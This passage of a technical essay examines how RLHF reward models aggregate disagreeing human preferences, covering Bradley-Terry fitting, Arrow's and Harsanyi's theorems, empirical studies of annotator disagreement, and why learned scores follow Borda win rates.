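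Transitivity can fail when a judge overlooks small differences. Suppose reply A is the warmest but has several factual errors, C is cold but has none, and B is in between. The judge may prefer A to B and B to C because the warmer reply is only slightly less accurate, yet prefer C to A because the gap in accuracy is too large to ignore. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three choices gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair even though the judge has a firm preference in each.

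Preferences can violate independence because of risk aversion, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan note, or because of a limit on average harm. (They call the axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which usually refers to a different condition, from Kenneth Arrow.) Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that gives harmful responses at most 1 percent of the time. Policy P is very helpful but harmful 2 percent of the time, and policy Q is much less helpful but never harmful. The developer prefers Q. Then suppose each policy is mixed half and half with one that refuses every request. The mixture with P is harmful 1 percent of the time, which is within the limit. It is also more helpful than the mixture with Q, so the developer now prefers it. No score averaged over responses can reproduce this reversal. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also violate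 continuity.

Psychologists have documented many ways people's choices violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can express rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does little to help developers using RLHF, because their main evidence about annotators' goals is the choices annotators make.

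### Arrow's theorem

Suppose now that every annotator satisfies all four axioms. The group may still break them, since a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Arrow, an economist, showed in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns the rankings of individuals into a ranking for the group:

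- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.

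With more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five.

A reward model assigns numbers to responses, so it always produces a ranking and must violate one of the other conditions, typically the last. Suppose that 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Against a random alternative, A wins 60 percent of the time and B wins 70 percent. Now suppose the 40 percent move C below A, so that their ranking becomes B, A, C. A's win rate rises to 80 percent, while B's stays at 70. Fitted Bradley-Terry scores follow this win rate, so A overtakes B even though no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

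Whether that is a defect depends on what a ranking can convey. Arrow let his rules use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. On that view, we can't learn anything usable about how strongly someone prefers B to A from their placing C between the two. His theorem rules out a satisfactory group ranking based on individual rankings alone, but one might still be possible with other information.

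### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi took a different route in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. He then added one link between them, known as Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows, in the notation of Mongin (1994), that the group's utility is

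u = Σ aᵢ uᵢ + b,

a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. A reward function for a group that disagrees is therefore possible in principle. It is the weighted sum of its members' utilities for each response.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses a stronger Pareto principle to explain why the group's value is a sum. Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. We set the group's scale at 1 for both getting bananas and 0 for both getting coconuts, and write x for the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so each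 is indifferent and the group must be too. The first toss is worth x/2. The second is worth half the value of Ann getting the apple and Bob a coconut, plus half the value of Ann getting a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Since the tosses are equally good, x is the sum of those two values.

The value of Ann's apple to the group is her own utility for it times a weight. Her utility for the apple is 0.6 if she is indifferent between it and another lottery, which gives her a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut. Her weight is the group's utility for the outcome in which she gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut. Calculating the sum therefore requires knowing how strongly each person prefers one thing to another and how much each person's utility counts.

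Rankings are not enough. For example, Ann wants blunt comments on a draft, Bob wants gentle ones, and both rank moderate comments second.

| Comments | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gentle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Moderate, if both dislike a compromise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Moderate, if both can live with one | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

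With equal weights, moderate comments are the worst choice in one case and the best in the other, even though neither Ann's nor Bob's ranking changes. They split evenly on every pair in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three options equal scores. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to ask Ann whether she would swap moderate comments for a coin toss between blunt and gentle ones. Standard labelling does not include such questions, and how often people choose an option shows how strongly they prefer it only under further assumptions.

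The weights are harder to obtain, because nothing in Ann's or Bob's preferences determines them. If Ann's weight is 0.8, blunt comments are best even when both could accept a compromise. Putting everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally is not as neutral as it looks, because it gives someone who hardly cares as much influence as someone who cares a great deal. In RLHF, the number of labels acts as a crude weight that few people would defend as fair. An annotator who supplies 500 comparisons affects the training loss about ten times as much as one who supplies 50.

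Harsanyi meant the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen thought the theorem had little relevance to that view (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015). A common objection is that utilities derived from preferences over lotteries may not measure well-being, since they also reflect how a person feels about risk. This matters less if the reward function only has to represent what people prefer than if developers want to claim that a higher score means people are better off on average.

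Another objection concerns fairness, and the assumption at fault is probably that the group satisfies independence. With equal weights, always giving blunt comments, always giving gentle ones and tossing a coin each time all score 0.5. No weighted sum can represent the view that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both Ann and Bob a chance.

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that the theorem fails when people have different beliefs, and suggests evaluating everyone's preferences with one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own. For example, two annotators who both want a patient to recover will disagree about medical advice if only one believes in a herbal remedy. Under Pitis's proposal, a developer would combine their utilities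 for recovery and take the probabilities from the best available evidence. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the annotators' choices, which mix their beliefs with their goals.

### Groups that differ in patience

Pitis's main result is that even Harsanyi's sum can fail to be a Markov reward when people discount the future at different rates. His example applies to one person with two aims as well as to two people. Each day an agent either works or plays. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted values gives:

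| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. If it does this every day, it follows the worst plan in the table.

This happens because the weights shift. Today, the agent counts tomorrow's play at half its value and tomorrow's work at nine tenths, but when tomorrow arrives it counts both in full. Pitis proves that no group preference can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference and consistency over time if it must handle members with any combination of discount factors. The proof also assumes two technical conditions, one of which is that every member has some influence. The problem disappears if all the discount factors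 are equal.

His remedy is to carry the weights over from step to step, multiplying each by its aim's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, compared with 2.68 for playing once more, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reward now depends on the past, but only through one extra number for each aim. But the aim with the higher discount factor comes to dominate. After ten days, work has about 357 times the weight of play, and the first day's preferences determine all the later ones. Pitis therefore also proposes letting the old weights fade gradually, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

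None of this affects the scoring of single responses, because once the response is written, the group has no later choice at which it could abandon its plan. Annotators may differ in patience when they judge a piece of advice. For example, one may care about relief today and another about health in ten years. But each person's utility for the response already reflects their patience, so Harsanyi's sum can account for the difference.

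The result does apply to long conversations and to agents that work for several people over weeks. A pupil may want tonight's homework answers from an AI tutor, while a parent cares more about the exam in June. A tutor that adds up their wishes again each evening could give away the answers every time while always planning to start teaching the next day. To use Pitis's remedy, the developer would need to know how steeply the pupil and the parent each discount the future, which comparisons of single responses do not show.

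## How much do the people who supply preferences disagree, and why?

The theorems above show which conflicts between preferences would cause trouble, but not how often annotators have them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) provides one of the larger recent measurements. For each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, three experts from a pool of 16 chose the better report. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs.

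Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here kappa was (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.43. It was highest for reports on law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). The experts agreed on roughly 75 percent of the legal comparisons and 67 percent of the artistic ones, a smaller difference than one might expect.

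Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, for about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw less disagreement than there had been among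 the annotators.

The 60 to 75 percent agreement between reward models and people cited earlier comes from papers published from 2020 to 2022. Some newer figures are no higher. The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched 64 to 68 percent of individual labels, and the model trained on the report comparisons matched 65.7 percent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Existing reward models picked the preferred answer only 58.8 percent of the time, even though the test included only strong preferences. However, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) notes that leading reward models exceed 95 percent on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, so agreement apparently depends more on which pairs of answers are tested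 than on the year.

A model can match experts' labels more often than two experts agree with each other. If 80 percent of experts prefer one report, two random experts agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that sides with the majority matches 80 percent of the labels. The study of research reports therefore doesn't justify treating 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels, or attributing most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. A model at 65.7 percent may still be making many mistakes that ambiguity doesn't explain.

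### Telling the causes apart

A split vote can have at least four causes. An annotator may have made an error, the prompt may have left open what the user wanted, people may have lasting differences in taste or values, or one person's judgement may change between occasions. More data can help tell these causes apart.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Error | People reverse their choices without any pattern, and a clear majority emerges as more people vote |
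| Underspecified prompt | People agree once the prompt supplies the missing detail |
| Stable differences between people | Each person repeats their own choice, and those who disagree on one pair also disagree on similar pairs |
| Change within one person | Choices reverse along with the time, the purpose, the interface or the order of the tasks |

Repeated judgements are the most informative of these and the rarest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent where the first preference had been strong and 58.6 percent where it had been slight. (A switch to "about the same" counts as a change.)

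The sample is small, but the figure affects how we should interpret agreement between people. Leaving ties aside, someone who gives their settled answer 80 percent of the time, and the opposite answer otherwise, will repeat themselves 68 percent of the time. Two such people with identical settled preferences will also agree with each other 68 percent of the time. An agreement rate of about 70 percent is therefore compatible with no lasting disagreement. This doesn't show that the experts who judged reports had the same settled preferences, because their task was different. To find out, someone would have to measure how often the experts repeat their own answers and how often they agree with each other on the same pairs.

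Collecting more labels per pair also gives a more accurate measure of disagreement. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), all 100 annotators judged the same 400 pairs, each matching an AI answer with a real one from an online platform. If people split 80 to 20 on a pair, a panel of four will divide evenly about 15 percent of the time, whereas a panel of 100 almost never will.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out what repeated votes from the same person can add. Suppose that 70 percent of people prefer B to A by a score gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, and 30 percent prefer A by a gap of 3. If each person votes once, A gets 47 percent of the votes. A would get the same share if everyone were nearly indifferent, with a slight preference for B. Collecting single votes from more people can't distinguish these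 two populations, although average welfare favours A in the divided one and B in the other. If everyone votes twice, 70 percent of people in the divided population give the same answer both times, compared with 50 percent in the nearly indifferent one.

Two votes per person are not always enough, because populations can differ in subtler ways. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of votes needed from each person on each task grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average welfare between two of the models being ranked. Estimating each person's utility and averaging the estimates can require a number of votes that grows with 1/Δ², because estimates based on only a few votes are biased. One of their algorithms chooses the number of votes at random, and in simulations with gaps from 0.06 to 0.002 it used between 1 and 2.24 votes on average.

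Few datasets come close to having these repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena, a public site where visitors compare language models, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. Their own experiments use constructed populations, some with scores fitted to Arena votes, so they show how many votes a method needs but not how divided real users are. The theory also assumes that a person's repeated votes are independent, which fails if people remember what they chose the first time.

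### What annotators disagree about

To find out why preferences diverge, Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes to them. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
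| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

People sometimes disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings, and one more sentence from the user would have settled which was right. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. Clarifying the question would not resolve that disagreement, because some people simply want more detail.

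Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotator error. Their evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators or have them judge again. If one response is much longer, a split vote will look like a disagreement about length even if one annotator just skimmed. Their categories include errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, but not carelessness by the annotators. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

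Clearer criteria can remove much of the disagreement. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two people rated how far an answer followed a given user preference on a scale from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.27 to 0.72 after calibration, although the second figure does not come from fresh examples. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged outputs against a written criterion for each example and reached 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. The researchers also discarded 15 percent of the samples because the annotators could not agree. Such procedures produce more consistent labels, but when the criterion is a matter of taste, they may only teach annotators to apply someone else's taste.

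### Recording who the annotators are

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to link preferences to the people who hold them. In November and December 2023, they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves in a survey and then held up to six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good, and asked the models to keep to 50 words, which limited the influence of length.

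The models' ranking depended on who was judging and what they discussed. PaLM 2 fell four places when only American participants were counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among African participants. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. These shifts may be partly due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

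Participants chose their own topics, so differences between groups could come from what they asked. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared people who had asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Differences between people persisted. This is some of the best evidence for stable differences, but no participant rated the same answers twice, so some of the remaining disagreement could be noise.

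In the American sample, the most popular model had at most a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others. Random choice would give 25 percent, so there was a clear favourite, but more than half of the participants would have chosen a different model. Kirk and colleagues also found that when random samples of 100 men chose the model, the result tended to be worse for everyone else than when a representative sample chose.

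### Changes within one person

PRISM also provides tentative evidence that people's priorities depend on context. In the survey, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality or creativity were to them. They later rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing a particular answer, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may explain this, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

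The interface can also affect which preference an annotator records. An annotator who would call a tie on a five-point scale has to choose a side on an eight-point scale, which has no middle. Lambert reports that developers have used both kinds of scale, and that little research exists on how subtle changes to an interface affect users. For example, he says people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. He also warns that the opening words of a response can disproportionately influence the choice. Another open question is whether people should judge responses to their own prompts, since they may favour the response that flatters them.

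Fatigue and drift over a long session are plausible causes of disagreement, but they are harder to document. A direct test would show annotators the same pair early and late in a session, and vary the order of pairs from person to person. Without such a test, researchers can't distinguish fatigue from carelessness.

### Do reward models register the disagreement?

A reward model that registered disagreement would give similar scores to two responses that divide people, and very different scores to two responses on which people agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models trained on each dataset and with two large public reward models. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. The standard reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5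 expected from guessing.

Part of the reason may be that developers usually train on majority votes, which turn a three-to-one split into the same label as a unanimous choice. But training on every individual label did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered the average predicted probability for clear preferences from 0.79 to 0.67 and left AUROC at 0.44. The model had become less confident in general without learning which pairs were contested. (With enough votes on a single pair, a Bradley-Terry model would fit the split, but a network has to predict it for pairs it has never seen.)

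A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 did somewhat better at distinguishing clear preferences from the rest. Its mean reward gap was 1.57 for clear preferences, 1.22 for contested ones and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. These differences were too small to identify individual cases.

Language models prompted to judge responses have the same weakness. On MultiPref, such a judge declared a winner in 73.8 percent of contested pairs and 73.1 percent of clear ones. Where annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply with a request, the judge favoured the complying response in 68 percent of pairs and the refusal in 18 percent. A developer who used this judge would settle disagreements among annotators without noticing them.

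### Preferences that no annotator supplied

Some of what a reward model favours comes from the pretrained model it was built on rather than from its annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, Meta's and Google's open model families. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

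Different training data might have explained the gap, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and this did not work for Qwen, a third family of models. The results show that two reward models can rank answers differently after learning from the same people. However, the test used one-word answers and concentrated on two kinds of value, so it doesn't show how much the effect matters for a full response.

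Elle compared seven reward models' scores for answers to American opinion survey questions with the answers given by 60 demographic groups. She converted the scores into percentages and measured how far they were from the percentage of each group that chose each answer. When the groups were ranked by how closely they matched each model, the rankings were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a group's perspective did not correct the imbalance.

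These rankings can mislead because a reward model with small score gaps produces nearly even percentages, so it will appear to match whichever groups are most divided, even if it favours none of their opinions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers 27 reward models and finds that leading ones give higher scores to text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but also to text that repeats stereotypes about gender and profession. Averaging these opposite tendencies can give a biased model an overall bias score near zero.

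### Where treating disagreement as noise does little harm

Halpern and colleagues grant that standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. If annotators prefer the same response but each picks it only 80 percent of the time, a majority of three still picks it 90 percent of the time, and a majority of five 94 percent. A reward model that learns from thousands of similar pairs can average out such errors even with one label per pair. Disagreement also does little harm when preferences are slight, because someone who barely prefers the rejected response is almost as satisfied with the other one.

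The evidence for high agreement is best where annotators apply a narrow criterion. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether a remembered preference applied to a situation. When they had to say which of several replies were acceptable, they chose exactly the same set in only 62 percent of situations. (High raw agreement can also be uninformative. On another question in the same study it was 97.75 percent, but kappa was −0.01, because nearly all the answers were the same.)

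People also largely agree that factual accuracy matters. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread, whereas their ratings of whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' judgements of correctness almost perfectly matched their judgements of overall quality. If only one of two responses contains a plain mistake, a vote for that response is probably an error. We can't assume that dissenting votes are errors when people disagree about creative writing, refusals, controversial topics or the right length for an answer.

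A prompt's subject is only a rough guide to which kind of case it is. Someone in MultiPref asked what Schrödinger's cat is, and the annotators disagreed over how technical the explanation should be. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be correct, and then the label records only which one the annotator liked better. As language models make fewer factual mistakes, presumably more comparisons will be of this kind, and developers will be able to safely dismiss a smaller share of disagreement as noise.

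## What does one reward model learn when people disagree?

A reward model gives each response one score, even when annotators disagree for reasons other than error. Under idealised conditions, the model ranks responses by Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. The score comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to the preferences of a divided population are therefore using a voting rule, usually without having chosen it.

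### Why the scores follow win rates

Suppose there is one prompt with a finite list of responses, annotators supply unlimited comparisons spread equally over all the pairs, and training can set each response's score freely. Let p(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y, and let r(x) be the score of x.

1. The loss for a pair is −p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x)). Its slope with respect to r(x) is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y), which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
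2. At the minimum, the slopes for all the pairs that contain x add up to zero. The sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over the other responses y therefore equals the sum of p(x, y). In other words, each response wins as often under the model as it does in the data.
3. Add ½ to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself. The left side is now f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all the responses, including x.
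4. The function f is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. So x has a higher score than y exactly when x has the higher win rate.

The proof assumes that some finite set of scores minimizes the loss. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, training can keep lowering the loss by raising that response's score. A small penalty on large scores prevents this, and the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

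Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 article on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and others stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) states it for RLHF with hidden context. The hidden context may be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or which of two sets of instructions the annotator received. The proof uses only the shares p(x, y), so it holds whichever of these caused the disagreement.

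They also checked the result in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. The average utility rises steadily up to option 1, but the Borda score drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where the options become divisive. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, so a policy trained on them would prefer an option just below 0.8 to the one with the highest average utility.

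### A majority favourite in second place

Suppose 55 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare all three pairs equally often. A majority prefers A to each of the other responses, which makes A the Condorcet winner. But B wins 72.5 percent of its comparisons and A wins 55 percent, so the reward model ranks B first. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

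| Preference | Actual share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 63 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 45 percent do. More data wouldn't correct this error, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces B about 200 times as often as A.

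If we remove C and refit the scores, A outranks B by 0.20. With the same β, the policy now produces A about seven times as often as B, although nobody has changed their mind about either response. Which of the two ranks higher depends on how often C appears among the alternatives. B beats C 45 percentage points more often than A does. When the alternative is A or B, A's win rate is 5 points higher than B's, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. B therefore ranks above A whenever C makes up more than 10 percent of the sampled alternatives.

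Classical rewards do not depend on the alternatives. In chess, for example, checkmate is worth +1 whatever other moves the program considered. A frozen reward model is still formally a valid reward function, but its scores partly reflect which other responses annotators saw during data collection. Those responses usually come from a language model, so a response may score well because it is good or because that model tended to produce weak alternatives.

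This dependence also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. This is a well-known weakness of Borda's rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it applies to RLHF. In the example, supporters of A can help it by claiming to prefer C to B. If slightly more than 35 percent of all annotators (about two thirds of A's supporters) do this, B's win rate falls below 55 percent and A comes first.

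### When no set of scores fits

The predictions in the table are wrong because no three scores can reproduce the actual shares. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if and only if each response x can be assigned a positive number h(x) such that the odds of preferring x to y are h(x)/h(y). The odds of preferring A to C must then equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. If 55 percent prefer A to B and 80 percent prefer B to C, those odds are 1.22 and 4, so an exact fit requires the odds of preferring A to C to be 4.89, or 83 percent.

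People can easily break this condition without contradicting one another. Suppose half the population scores A two points above both B and C, while the other half scores A and B equally and C two points lower. Each half follows its own Bradley-Terry model exactly. Across the whole population, 69 percent choose A over B and 69 percent choose B over C. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, 83 percent would then choose A over C, but 88 percent do.

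Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that ten responses form 45 pairs, but a Bradley-Terry model has only nine independent score gaps. It must use these to reproduce the share of people who prefer one response to the other in every pair. They also describe a requirement that would still apply if another standard function replaced the logistic one. If majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of those two. In the example, that majority would have to be 100 percent, but only 55 percent prefer A to C, so the preferences violate the requirement even though the majority preferences contain no cycle.

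Pukdee and colleagues show that an exact fit is guaranteed if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources. For example, a developer might pair responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one and always mark the strong model's response as chosen. The score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce the response. An exact fit is not guaranteed when the data are comparisons by people who disagree.

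When no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this model minimises the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. In the example, its three divergences total 0.34. For the best model that scores A at least as high as B, they total 0.38. That model predicts the comparison between A and B better, but the other two pairs worse.

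The model's ranking can also depend on the weights, meaning how often annotators compared each pair. If they compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the nearest model would rank A first. The simple Borda result does not apply to such uneven data, although each response still wins as often overall under the model as it does in the data. The weights make no difference if an exact fit exists and training has unlimited data on every pair. Otherwise, the developer's choice of pairs helps determine which shares the model gets wrong.

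### Near-duplicate responses

A language model may give the same answer in many wordings, and each wording counts as another alternative. Suppose the sample contains nine paraphrases of A, one B and one C, and annotators judge all nine paraphrases alike. C is then one response in eleven, which is less than 10 percent, so A outranks B. With seven paraphrases, C would be one in nine and B would still rank first. The ranking here depends on how often the model rephrases an answer, which is unrelated to what people want.

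Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call very similar responses approximate clones. They require that adding an approximate clone of an existing response barely change any score, and that the two responses score nearly the same. They prove that standard reward learning does not meet these requirements. They propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

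Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three points on a square, which account for 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent of its area. When they add a fourth point next to one of the 37.5 percent points, that pair accounts for 42 percent and the other two points for 34 and 24 percent, so the new point's weight comes mostly from its neighbour. They prove that the weighted method meets their requirement, provided that each person's utility changes smoothly between similar responses.

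Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. They used the same model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average score on the original data, but descriptions of art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method's averages hardly changed. This shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but the annotators were simulated, and the researchers do not claim to know how common such near-duplicates are in practice. The theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair, but a response in a real dataset may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

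The remedy also requires choosing a similarity measure and the boundaries of the response space. The weighted model ranks responses by their weighted win rates, so in the example B beats A if more than 10 percent of the space lies closest to C. The number of paraphrases no longer matters much, but the ranking now depends on how the chosen network places responses in that space, which has no obvious connection to what annotators think of A and B.

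### Majority-vote labels

Developers often collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. If the panels are large enough to find the true majority every time, p(x, y) becomes either 1 or 0. A response's Borda score is then the share of its majority contests that it wins. Ranking by this number is known as Copeland's rule, and it puts A first in the example, with two wins against one for B and none for C. (The scores need a penalty on their size here, because A now wins every recorded comparison.)

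Small panels make less difference. A majority of three annotators favours A over B 57 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a single annotator, so B still has the highest win rate. B falls to second only if A wins more than two thirds of its contests with B, which takes at least 19 votes per pair with odd-sized panels. The usual panels of three to five would leave the ranking unchanged.

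Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority, and it produces ties when majority preferences form a cycle. Maximal lotteries use a distribution over responses instead of breaking such ties arbitrarily.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the shares p(x, y) are enough to apply either Borda's or Copeland's rule. A developer could therefore train a network to predict the shares, then choose a rule. This would make the choice explicit, but among rules that award points for a response's place in each person's ranking, only Borda's can be calculated from the shares. Counting first choices, for instance, requires knowing each person's favourite, which cannot generally be worked out from the shares.

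### Overruling a unanimous preference

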